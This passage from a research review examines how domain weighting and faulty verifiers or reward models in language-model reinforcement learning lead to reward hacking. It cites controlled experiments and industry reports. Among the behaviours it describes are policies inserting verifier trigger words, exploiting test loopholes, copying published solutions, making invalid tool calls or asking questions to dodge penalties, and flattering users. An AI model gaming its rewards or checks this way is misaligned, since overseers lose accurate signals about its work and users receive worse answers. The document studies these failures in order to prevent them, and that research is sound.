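Larger gains appeared in a newer model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. When factual questions made up 75% of its training prompts, the combined log and difficulty weights raised accuracy in two rare domains, from 57.9% to 82.6% on film-review classification and from 22.3% to 35.7% on a hard mathematics test. When mathematics was the dominant domain, the same weights lowered accuracy on that test from 43.4% to 41.7%. Developers hope for this combination of large gains in rare domains and a small loss in the common one, and the reward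 in this experiment was dependable.

Zhou and colleagues did not test learned rewards. They also did not systematically study how the weights interact with the KL coefficient, which would have shown whether a weight changes the endpoint of training or only its speed.

### Weights that follow success

In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), Ramesh and colleagues applied worst-group training to reinforcement learning. Group DRO cannot rely on GRPO's loss to identify the worst tasks, because that loss is close to zero both when every response is right and when every response is wrong. They instead used each task's average reward, and added a measure of recent improvement so that tasks where the model is improving quickly get less weight than tasks where it has stalled. They also kept sampling prompts until each task's share of the usable gradients matched its intended weight.

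Accuracy on the worst task rose by 16 to 28 percentage points compared with standard GRPO. In the experiment with three tasks, the worst task reached 50% accuracy in half as many steps. A weight that affects the update can clearly speed up learning in the domain it favors, which supports the premise that upweighting increases optimization pressure there. The tasks were puzzles, mathematics and science questions with checkable answers, so the model had few errors in the reward to exploit.

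If the policy found an answer that a faulty scorer wrongly gave full reward, the task's average reward would rise, so these reward-based weights would give the task less weight. Frequency weights would stay high as long as the domain stayed rare. Reward-based weights would therefore partly limit reward hacking, but they would also make the exploited domain look solved and shift training to other domains.

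Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems by how often the policy solves them and update the groups as it improves. With eight attempts per problem, three models trained this way solved 9% to 13% more problems, in relative terms, than with GRPO. The method multiplies advantages by a group weight that grows with a loss that includes the KL penalty. In principle, a group could therefore gain weight just because the policy has already moved far from the reference model on its problems. The experiments used verifiable mathematics, so they provide little evidence about whether this matters with a poor reward model.

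In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) give more weight to prompts with low success rates. GRPO weights each prompt by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of responses that earned the reward. Their "linear" version uses 1 − ρ instead, and their "plateau" version uses a constant weight below a success rate of one half. Under GRPO, a prompt with one success in 16 gets about half the weight of a prompt where half the responses succeed. It gets the same weight as that prompt in the plateau version and nearly twice the weight in the linear version.

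The researchers tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that began with 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose to about 80% with asymmetric weights and about 74% with GRPO. The curves were similar until around step 200, when GRPO leveled off while many hard prompts remained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics from a similarly low start showed a smaller gain. Two models that already reasoned well showed neither a gain nor a loss.

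Their theory explains why the starting point matters. For a single prompt with weight ω, the success rate changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho(1-\rho)\,\omega(\rho)$$

where β here penalizes movement away from the previous policy. With a fixed total budget of weight, the quickest route to a target success rate uses ω in proportion to 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is GRPO's own choice. But when successes are rare, the policy has to write about 1/ρ responses to find one. Counting responses instead of updates changes the best weight to 1/(ρ√(1 − ρ)), which favors hard prompts much more strongly.

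The derivation assumes a perfect verifier. Random verifier errors multiply the calculated speed by J, so the heavier weight also speeds up unlearning when J is negative. False positives on hard prompts also gain much more influence, because the advantage of a lone rewarded response in a group of 16 rises from 3.9 in GRPO to 8 in the plateau version and 15 in the linear version, whether or not the response is correct.

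Asymmetric weights also act on groups in which every response failed, which GRPO ignores. The linear version gives each of these responses an advantage of −1. In the puzzle experiments, removing this feature from the plateau version hurt performance. With a strict verifier, however, many of these groups contain correct answers. If a policy answers 20% of questions correctly and a rule checker passes only 47% of correct answers, as one did on science questions in the audits, more than 60% of the all-failed groups of eight would contain at least one correct response. The update would push these correct responses down along with the incorrect ones.

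Another approach is to choose weights by their effect on separate data. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns how often to sample each training prompt by maximizing accuracy on a held-out target set. This improved results on six mathematics benchmarks with models of three sizes. Clean target sets protected supervised models from wrong labels in a similar way. A target set might also protect a policy if its grades were more reliable than those in the training data, because prompts that taught the policy to fool the training scorer would not raise accuracy on the target set.

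### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary both the weight and the reward error of each domain in the same reinforcement learning runs, although this literature is growing fast and one may exist. Supervised studies vary weights and label errors together, but their models do not generate the data they learn from. In the reinforcement learning studies, the policy does generate its own data, but the rewards were chosen for their reliability.

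A small version would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could take the setup of Zhou and colleagues, keep exact matching in the common domains, and change only the grader in one rare domain. One grader would stay exact. A second would pass a random 5% of wrong answers. A third would pass wrong answers only if they contained a particular phrase, and these would also make up 5% of wrong answers at the start of training. Researchers would run each grader with domain weights of 1, 3 and 9. Exact matching, hidden from the policy, would measure true accuracy in every run.

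For any two weights, the quantity of interest is the difference

$$D = (T_{\text{heavy, faulty}} - T_{\text{light, faulty}}) - (T_{\text{heavy, exact}} - T_{\text{light, exact}})$$

where *T* is true accuracy in the rare domain. The second bracket removes effects of the weight that have nothing to do with reward errors, such as the losses that Llama suffered under exact rewards. A negative D means that the faulty grader made the extra weight less useful. To show that the weight did harm, the first bracket must be negative as well.

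The test needs several weights because more pressure can first raise accuracy and then lower it, as in the earlier example of a phrase that always fools the verifier. Researchers who compared only two weights could report either a gain or a loss. They would also need to repeat each run with different random seeds and record the KL divergence in each domain, to confirm that the heavier weight moved the policy further. Running the same weights both as reward multipliers and as upsampling would test whether scaling the reward alone is more dangerous, as the theory suggests.

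To test whether scarcity itself creates exploitable errors, which a planted phrase cannot show, researchers would replace the altered graders with reward models trained on all, a tenth, or a hundredth of the rare domain's comparisons. They would leave the other domains' comparisons unchanged. Human raters or a much stronger grader would then have to judge the policy's answers, because a domain that needs a reward model usually has no answer key.

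## Experiments that train on faulty rewards

Several research groups have trained policies on rewards they knew to be wrong, then measured true accuracy with a more reliable check. None of them varied the weight on the faulty tasks, but their results still bear on the claim because the effect of extra weight depends on how the errors affect training. In these experiments, the errors' effects ranged from almost nothing to complete collapse.

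### Random errors

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and flipped unit-test verdicts at random during training. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. Each row of the table averages five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Accuracy after training | Share of the gain from exact verdicts |
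|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | Large loss |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the theory predicts speed less accurately. Under its law of motion, training with the strict verifier with a J of 0.3 and training with the verifier with a J of 0.7 should start out about equally fast, yet the strict one produced only 55% as much improvement. Small groups probably explain part of the shortfall, because the law assumes very large groups and these had eight responses. If all the problems were equally hard, the strict verifier would at first reward no responses in 73% of groups, compared with 6% for the other verifier.

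These runs were too short to test whether every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy. With a fixed budget, slower learning would leave a developer with a less accurate model.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses, partly because they studied a less harmful kind of error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In some runs they inverted the test results of a whole group of responses with a fixed probability, and in others they inverted the results of individual responses.

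At a rate of 10%, inverting whole groups and flipping individual responses corrupt the same share of results. Inverting a group only reverses the sign of every advantage in it. The other 90% of groups stay correct, so the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. When individual responses flip independently, only 43% of groups of eight have no flips, and the flips can change the ranking within the rest. The final reward on 90 validation problems was 0.884 with clean training, 0.883 with whole-group inversions and 0.863 with individual flips.

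Averaged over two late evaluations, whole-group inversions lowered performance by less than 1 point at rates up to 20% and by about 2 points at 30%. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Whole-group inversions also differ from a real verifier's errors, which tend to recur on the same prompt. Plesner and colleagues redrew the inversions each time a prompt came up, so a prompt with inverted results in one pass over the data would usually have correct ones in the next. If a verifier always inverted its verdicts on a prompt, J would be −1 for that prompt and training would steadily reinforce wrong answers.

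In two more runs, the researchers replaced the tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, validation reward peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached in clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This looks like overoptimization, but one run per judge is not enough to identify which of the smaller judge's weaknesses caused it.

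Gupta and Joshi list some less reassuring results for random errors. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions left a Qwen model at 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after clean training. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another study, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, either of which can turn slower learning into a lasting drop in scores. One model's tolerance to noise is therefore weak evidence about another's.

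### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic verifier errors, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain keyword. They had models add long decimal numbers, a task where a program can always compute the right answer. With an exact verifier, models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters improved from about 20% to about 90% accuracy in 500 steps. The researchers then built one fault at a time into the verifier.

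| Fault in the verifier | What the policy learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Nothing specific to the fault | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To use another format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in English | To answer in Chinese, or to confuse the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To be roughly right | Plateau |
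| Accepts any answer containing a harmless word | To put the word before its usual working | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to a bad habit | The habit, which replaced real calculation | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for the harmless word and 0.6% for the word linked to a bad habit, compared with 85.6% for clean training. On a plateau, training stalls because nearly every response passes, so nothing pushes the policy to improve its arithmetic or abandon it. A collapse happens when the rewarded behavior interferes with giving correct answers, so the policy unlearns what it could do before.

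To predict which of these would happen, Egashira and colleagues measured how well a pattern goes with right answers before training. They call this the pattern's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain pattern *t*, and A\* is the advantage each response would get from an exact verifier. If 20% of all responses are right, the standard deviation of the exact rewards is 0.4. The pattern's conditional advantage is then about (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4, or +0.25, if 30% of the responses with the pattern are right, and about −0.25 if only 10% are.

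The researchers repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded before they could do damage, while those with a positive one spread along with the right answers and ended in a plateau. Gupta and Joshi summarize these results as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the product of a trigger's initial frequency and its conditional advantage. They also report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

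The phrases came from a pool that appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's answers. The results therefore don't cover behaviors that a policy produces once in several thousand responses, though longer training might still uncover them.

Verifiers' error rates before training poorly predicted how well training went. The researchers halved the tolerance of the verifier that accepted answers close to the right one, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of it. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially in the larger model. Rewarding errors in only one direction probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

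*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares seven degraded verifiers, each with one faulty stage, against an exact reward. Training on one verifier that accepted too readily lowered true reward in every replication run, and policies hacked another over-accepting verifier even more.

Occasional exact rewards can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and an exact one during training. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. This only slowed the collapse, but using the exact verifier on every second step prevented it.

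Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. By that point the faulty verifier passed nearly everything, so its steps contributed almost no gradient and the policy learned almost entirely from the steps graded by the exact verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) audits some responses for correctness and uses the resulting labels to correct the updates. It reports less hacking and more correct answers in contextual bandits, a simple one-step form of reinforcement learning.

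### Leaky tests on real coding tasks

Experiments with planted faults don't show how often natural errors behave this way. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 Python tasks with two sets of tests. The original set has about three tests per task and lets many wrong programs pass. The replacement set has about 105 per task. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and thresholds before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

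Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and ran them against both sets of tests. Zhang defined a task's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the replacement tests among those that passed the original ones. Zhang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO for 400 steps, in five runs for each set of tests.

The audit predicted well where false positives would occur. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false positives during training was 0.80, and it stayed at 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. This gap of 43.8 percentage points barely varied between runs.

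Some correlation is unsurprising, since the audit and the training runs used the same tests on similar programs. But the result means a developer can find the tasks with the least reliable rewards before training starts, using few resources. Two smaller models from other families gave rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

Despite this concentration, training on the leaky tests hardly affected performance on new tasks. Zhang measured accuracy on 292 held-out tasks with the larger sets of tests. The policy trained on the replacement tests ended 0.20 points ahead. The upper end of the 95% bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the loss small. Training reward was 8.37 points higher under the original tests, but this gain did not carry over to new tasks.

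### Exposure without measurable harm

Exposure is the extent to which training rewards wrong responses. Harm is the true accuracy a policy loses compared with one trained on correct verdicts. The leaky-suite study provides strong evidence that exposure concentrates in tasks with weak checks, but no clear evidence that exposure caused harm.

Exposure can be high without much harm, perhaps partly because rewarded mistakes have too little in common for a policy to learn from them. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different. The untrained models also made the same characteristic errors on most of the tasks with persistent false positives. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes that the policy was already making, without teaching it a general way to fool the tests.

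The tests did sometimes produce bad updates. In about 12% of the groups where some program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage in the group went to wrong programs. On tasks where every passing program in the audit was wrong, 95% of the rewarded programs in groups with mixed results were false positives. So a lack of bad updates cannot explain the small gap in accuracy. The bad updates may have been too scattered to add up, or the runs may have been too short.

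The limits of the experiment matter here because training improved both policies only slightly. They gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on held-out tasks from the same collection and about 1.6 points on a second benchmark, or roughly 2 points overall. The 0.75-point bound is about a third of that gain, so leaky tests could have removed a substantial part of the benefit of training, although the best estimate is closer to a tenth.

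Averaging over all held-out tasks can also hide damage where checks are weak. On the 47 held-out tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, the policy trained on the replacement tests scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained on the original tests. But the difference depended heavily on five tasks, and in the second model family the policy trained on the original tests scored 1.4 points higher. A developer who upweights a rare domain needs to know the true accuracy in that domain, and the study cannot measure true accuracy precisely on its leaky tasks.

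Four hundred steps may also be too few for exploitation to appear. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that graded responses against written criteria. Policies began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. But Zhang ran the two smaller model families for 800 steps, with three runs for each set of tests, and found no growth in the share of groups where only wrong programs passed. The experiment was sensitive enough to make this result informative for one family, but for the other it would more often than not have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

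A larger policy might discover exploits that these small ones could not, but it can also hack the reward less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, using a crude reward that scored only the form of the response. A much larger model classified 42.6% of the responses from a 2-billion-parameter policy as reward hacking, compared with 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter policy. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter policy gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 55% of comparisons. The leaky-suite results do not show what would happen with a bigger model or longer programs.

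### Why the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy or have little effect, as with the leaky tests.

This explains some apparent contradictions. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while another study in the survey calls noisy data destructive, but the two studies use "noise" for very different things. The second study took its wrong answer keys from the policy's own mistakes, so each wrong key consistently rewarded an error the policy tended to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

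According to Gupta and Joshi, the outcome depends not only on structure but also on the policy's existing tendencies, the training budget and the strength of the KL penalty. Chance also plays a part. In one set of ten runs against the same judge, five collapsed, presumably because only some of the policies found the judge's weakness. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

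Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that another part of the answer is how many prompts share the same accepted wrong response. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, a setting small enough to calculate every response's probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They kept the number of verifier errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

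At the start, 12.8% of the reward went to wrong answers on an average problem. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84%. Results for the shared answer varied widely, with one of the ten runs reaching 56%. Tripling the learning rate made exploitation much worse.

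The difference arises because a policy uses the same parameters for every problem. Rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on other problems too, and accepting it makes it more likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered.

Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis about the wider literature, but it fits the main results. The trigger words in the arithmetic study worked on every problem and spread quickly. The buggy programs that a leaky test accepts for one Python task are useless on other tasks, and they did not spread.

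### What a higher weight would probably do

The predictions here are inferences from these experiments and the theory of domain weights. They assume a weight that changes the update, unlike a reward multiplier in standard GRPO.

If a rare domain has random errors, extra weight should help when J is positive and hurt when it is negative. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as training with exact verdicts. Doubling the domain's weight would therefore roughly offset this slowdown, provided the updates stay small.

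A heavier weight should also reduce the harm from systematic rejections of right answers, since it would shorten the delay they cause. It would not help if the verifier rejected every answer in the domain, because there would be no training signal for the weight to multiply.

If a fault causes a plateau, the weight would mostly make the plateau arrive sooner. In a single domain with small updates and no KL penalty, the policy would follow the same path faster and stall at about the same accuracy. A fault that causes collapse is more dangerous, because a run that would have ended before the bad behavior took over might now collapse within its training budget.

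Reliable domains in the same run might limit such a habit, much as the exact verifier did in the alternation experiment. If a faulty domain has 10% of the prompts and a weight of 9, it supplies half of the total weight in the update, and the reliable domains supply the other half. In the arithmetic study, an exact reward on half of the steps prevented collapse, but those steps covered the same kind of problem as the other steps. Exact rewards for mathematics would probably do less to stop a bad habit in legal writing.

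The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a weight could even determine whether a wrong response spreads. In a simplified version of their theory, a shared wrong answer becomes more common if the share of prompts on which it is rewarded exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. Suppose that the same wrong answer is rewarded on every prompt in the faulty domain and on no others, and that the pass rate is 30%. With equal weights, the faulty domain makes up 10% of the total weight, and training suppresses the answer. With a weight of 9, the domain makes up 50%, and training reinforces the answer. This calculation assumes that all prompts influence one another equally and start out equally likely to produce the answer. Neither assumption is realistic, so the exact threshold means little, but a weight could still plausibly push a run across one.

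Upweighting tasks with leaky tests would almost automatically increase exposure to false positives. About 15% of all rewarded programs in Zhang's main runs were false positives. If a developer sampled the flagged tasks three times as often and the policy behaved the same way, that share would rise to about 26%. Harm is much less certain, because the original exposure caused no detectable loss and more of the same scattered errors might not either.

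Yao and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They compared training on clear-cut data with training on data that included ambiguous cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, where their rewards were least reliable. Including the ambiguous cases raised the rate of reward hacking by 3 to 9 points across several rewards and the two smallest models. They warn that adding such cases without improving the reward makes hacking worse. However, ambiguous cases may also be harder to learn and harder for the judging model to classify, so the increase may not come entirely from the faulty reward.

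## Reports from large training runs and deployed models

AI companies train much larger policies than most of the research groups above, often with many rewards at once. Their reports show which reward errors occur without being deliberately introduced, but repeating a large run with one thing changed is usually too expensive. Without that control run, a report can show that a reward was faulty and that a behavior became more common, but usually not how much of the increase the fault caused.

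*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. The number of runs matters because chance affects the outcome. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that the point at which hacking takes off depends on the training recipe and chance, not only on the model's initial tendency to hack.

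### A reward for one personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an error in a small part of training. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI used a dedicated reward to train its models to adopt this style, but the reward unintentionally also gave higher scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

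OpenAI took months to find the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

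This concentration does not prove that the reward caused it, because the system prompt also encouraged whimsy and Nerdy users may have asked about different things. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends checking whether a word is overused compared with similar text, since raw counts can mislead. OpenAI's audit made a similar comparison, between reinforcement learning responses to the same task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and those that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the responses with these words higher. OpenAI does not report the size of the bonus, but even a small one can add up if it recurs across many prompts.

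OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion during training. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 4%, a rate of 0.01% without it would rise to almost 0.04%. A habit can spread across prompts because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers use a model's responses as supervised fine-tuning examples, and later models learn the habit from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

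OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

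A reward error in a small slice of training can therefore go unnoticed, partly because it has little effect on overall averages. In this case, there was no sharp drop in evaluation scores to alert the developers. The effects can also spread beyond the slice, so a developer who checks only the rare domain could miss some of the damage.

OpenAI does not report upweighting the Nerdy slice or blame a shortage of reward labels. The 2.5% is the slice's share of ChatGPT's responses, and its share of training is unknown. OpenAI reports no otherwise identical run without the Nerdy reward. The audit and the parallel rise make transfer the most likely explanation, but they don't show how much of it came from reinforcement learning and how much from recycled fine-tuning data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a way to study fine-tuning separately, by training on goblin-filled answers that a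 small model wrote under a similar nerdy prompt.

### Five million extra prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added about five million prompts to an original set of one million. The new prompts mainly covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and creative writing. The researchers used models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters.

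The reliability of the reward varied by task. A sandbox ran and tested programs. For other reasoning tasks, a reward model compared each response with a known answer. Creative writing and similar tasks had no known answer, so the reward model compared each response with the best of several samples that the model being trained had produced before reinforcement learning. A second reward model had chosen that sample, so errors in either reward model could affect the score.

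With the extra prompts, the smaller model scored 37.7 on the researchers' test set, the same as with the original prompts alone, and its performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined. But about 90% of the new prompts received reward scores above 0.5, the level at which a response is supposed to match its reference.

The researchers read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were reward hacking and were worse than the references, although a score above 0.5 could mean that the policy had improved on its reference. Hacking became more frequent and severe as scores rose. The researchers do not publish a count or describe a blind comparison, so the share of false improvements is unknown.

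Their remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps only the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest reward scores and adds them to the original million. The researchers first normalized scores within each domain, because a single cutoff would favor domains where the reward model gives low scores. They also changed the order of training, starting with coding, then adding mathematics, then using the full mix. The table compares this combined method with training on the original prompts.

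| Test | Model | Original prompts | Combined method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test set | 25B | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| First test set | 150B | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| Harder test set | 25B | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| Harder test set | 150B | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |
| Human evaluation | 150B | 64.4 | 67.6 | +3.2 |

The overall gain in the human evaluation was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but among individual skills only science and mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, showed a significant gain. On the harder automatic tests, the larger model gained 3.9 points in science and mathematics and 0.1 in instruction-following.

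Most of the larger model's gain seems to come from the choice of prompts. Pre-PPO alone raised its score on the harder tests from 34.0 to 35.1, and the new training order added another 0.3. Increasing the share of new prompts from a tenth to a fifth or a half made the smaller model worse.

We would expect this pattern if high-scoring prompts make hacking more likely, but it could also arise because the original data was better. The original data makes up about two thirds of the training set when a tenth of the new prompts are added, and less than a third when half are added. A run with a randomly chosen tenth of the new prompts would separate the two explanations, but Shen and colleagues do not report one.

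Low scores are also ambiguous, because a prompt can score low when it is hard, when hacking fails on it, or when the reward model wrongly rejects good responses. The researchers selected prompts using only the smaller model, so the larger model's hacking may have had a different pattern. Training order can also affect hacking. *SimHack* found that going from easy to hard prompts makes it worse, but that result is about difficulty within coding, not a move from coding to other subjects.

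The study gives stronger evidence about how the quality of the checks affects training. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks with automatic verifiers, but only until about step 2,800 on tasks with known answers and about step 2,100 on tasks without known answers. The tasks differed as well as the scorers, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that further training stops helping sooner when the reward has no firm reference.

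### A limit on preference-reward steps

DeepSeek limited how long its policy trained on a less reliable reward. The final reinforcement learning stage described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) ran for 1,700 steps and included preference rewards and general instruction data only in the last 400. Mathematics, coding and logic tasks used rule-based rewards throughout. The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen such models hacked in large-scale training.

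DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another DeepSeek model. In one run with this reward, the training reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The developers describe this as reward hacking and warn that training for more steps with preference rewards may cause more of it.

The step limit restricts how far the policy can move towards the preference reward. The KL penalty would have restricted it very little, because its coefficient was 0.001 in the first stage, a fortieth of DeepSeekMath's value, and the final stage kept most of the same settings.

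The falling programming score is limited evidence of reward hacking because the helpfulness data contained no reasoning questions. A policy could become more helpful in conversation and still lose programming skill. To show hacking in the narrower sense, the developers would have needed independent ratings of helpfulness on the same kinds of prompts. They also do not compare the 400-step limit with other limits, so it is a precaution rather than a measured optimum.

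Rule-based rewards also carry risks. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test of models using software tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with only rule-based rewards, did so in 13.9%. The test covers one model family under one protocol, but it is a reason not to assume that rule-based rewards are safe.

### Gaps that appear during training

In 2026, developers of agentic models reported finding many reward errors only after training had begun. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its training environments were audited before launch but still required 305 merged fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some environments leaked answers and others contained broken tasks, so the number of fixes is not a count of hacks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that found published solutions instead of working out repairs themselves.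 Adversarial screening also uncovered many exploits that its developers had not seen during training.

The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because these examples never received a negative reward, the policy learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

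Discarded examples cannot reinforce anything directly, but every penalty for an ordinary failure makes ordinary attempts less likely, which presumably left more probability for the ungraded responses. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, the policy avoided risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, since the reward did not penalize code the policy never wrote. The share of responses with edits fell until the team changed the reward. This gap in coverage involved a type of response, and it arose even though the product had a huge amount of data.

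### User feedback as a reward

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

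Adding a reward can weaken an existing one whose nominal weight stays the same. Suppose a developer using GRPO adds a second reward that is independent of the first and has the same variance within each group. The standard deviation of the total reward rises by a factor of 1.41, so the first reward's contribution to the advantage falls to 71% of what it was. OpenAI does not describe its algorithm or weights, so this example only shows how such a shift can happen.

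The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update in small live tests seemed to like it. User ratings could not independently check a reward built from user ratings. The case shows that a poorly balanced reward can pass a major developer's review, though OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not isolate the effect of the new signal, which was not confined to a rare domain.

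Meta came much closer to running a controlled experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the researchers upsampled these to 10% of a million training examples. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

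| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, because users often react at the end of a conversation. With a weight of 0.3, the policy sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. The researchers did not see this at 0.1, although most of the increase in "bye" was already present at that weight. Both weighted versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

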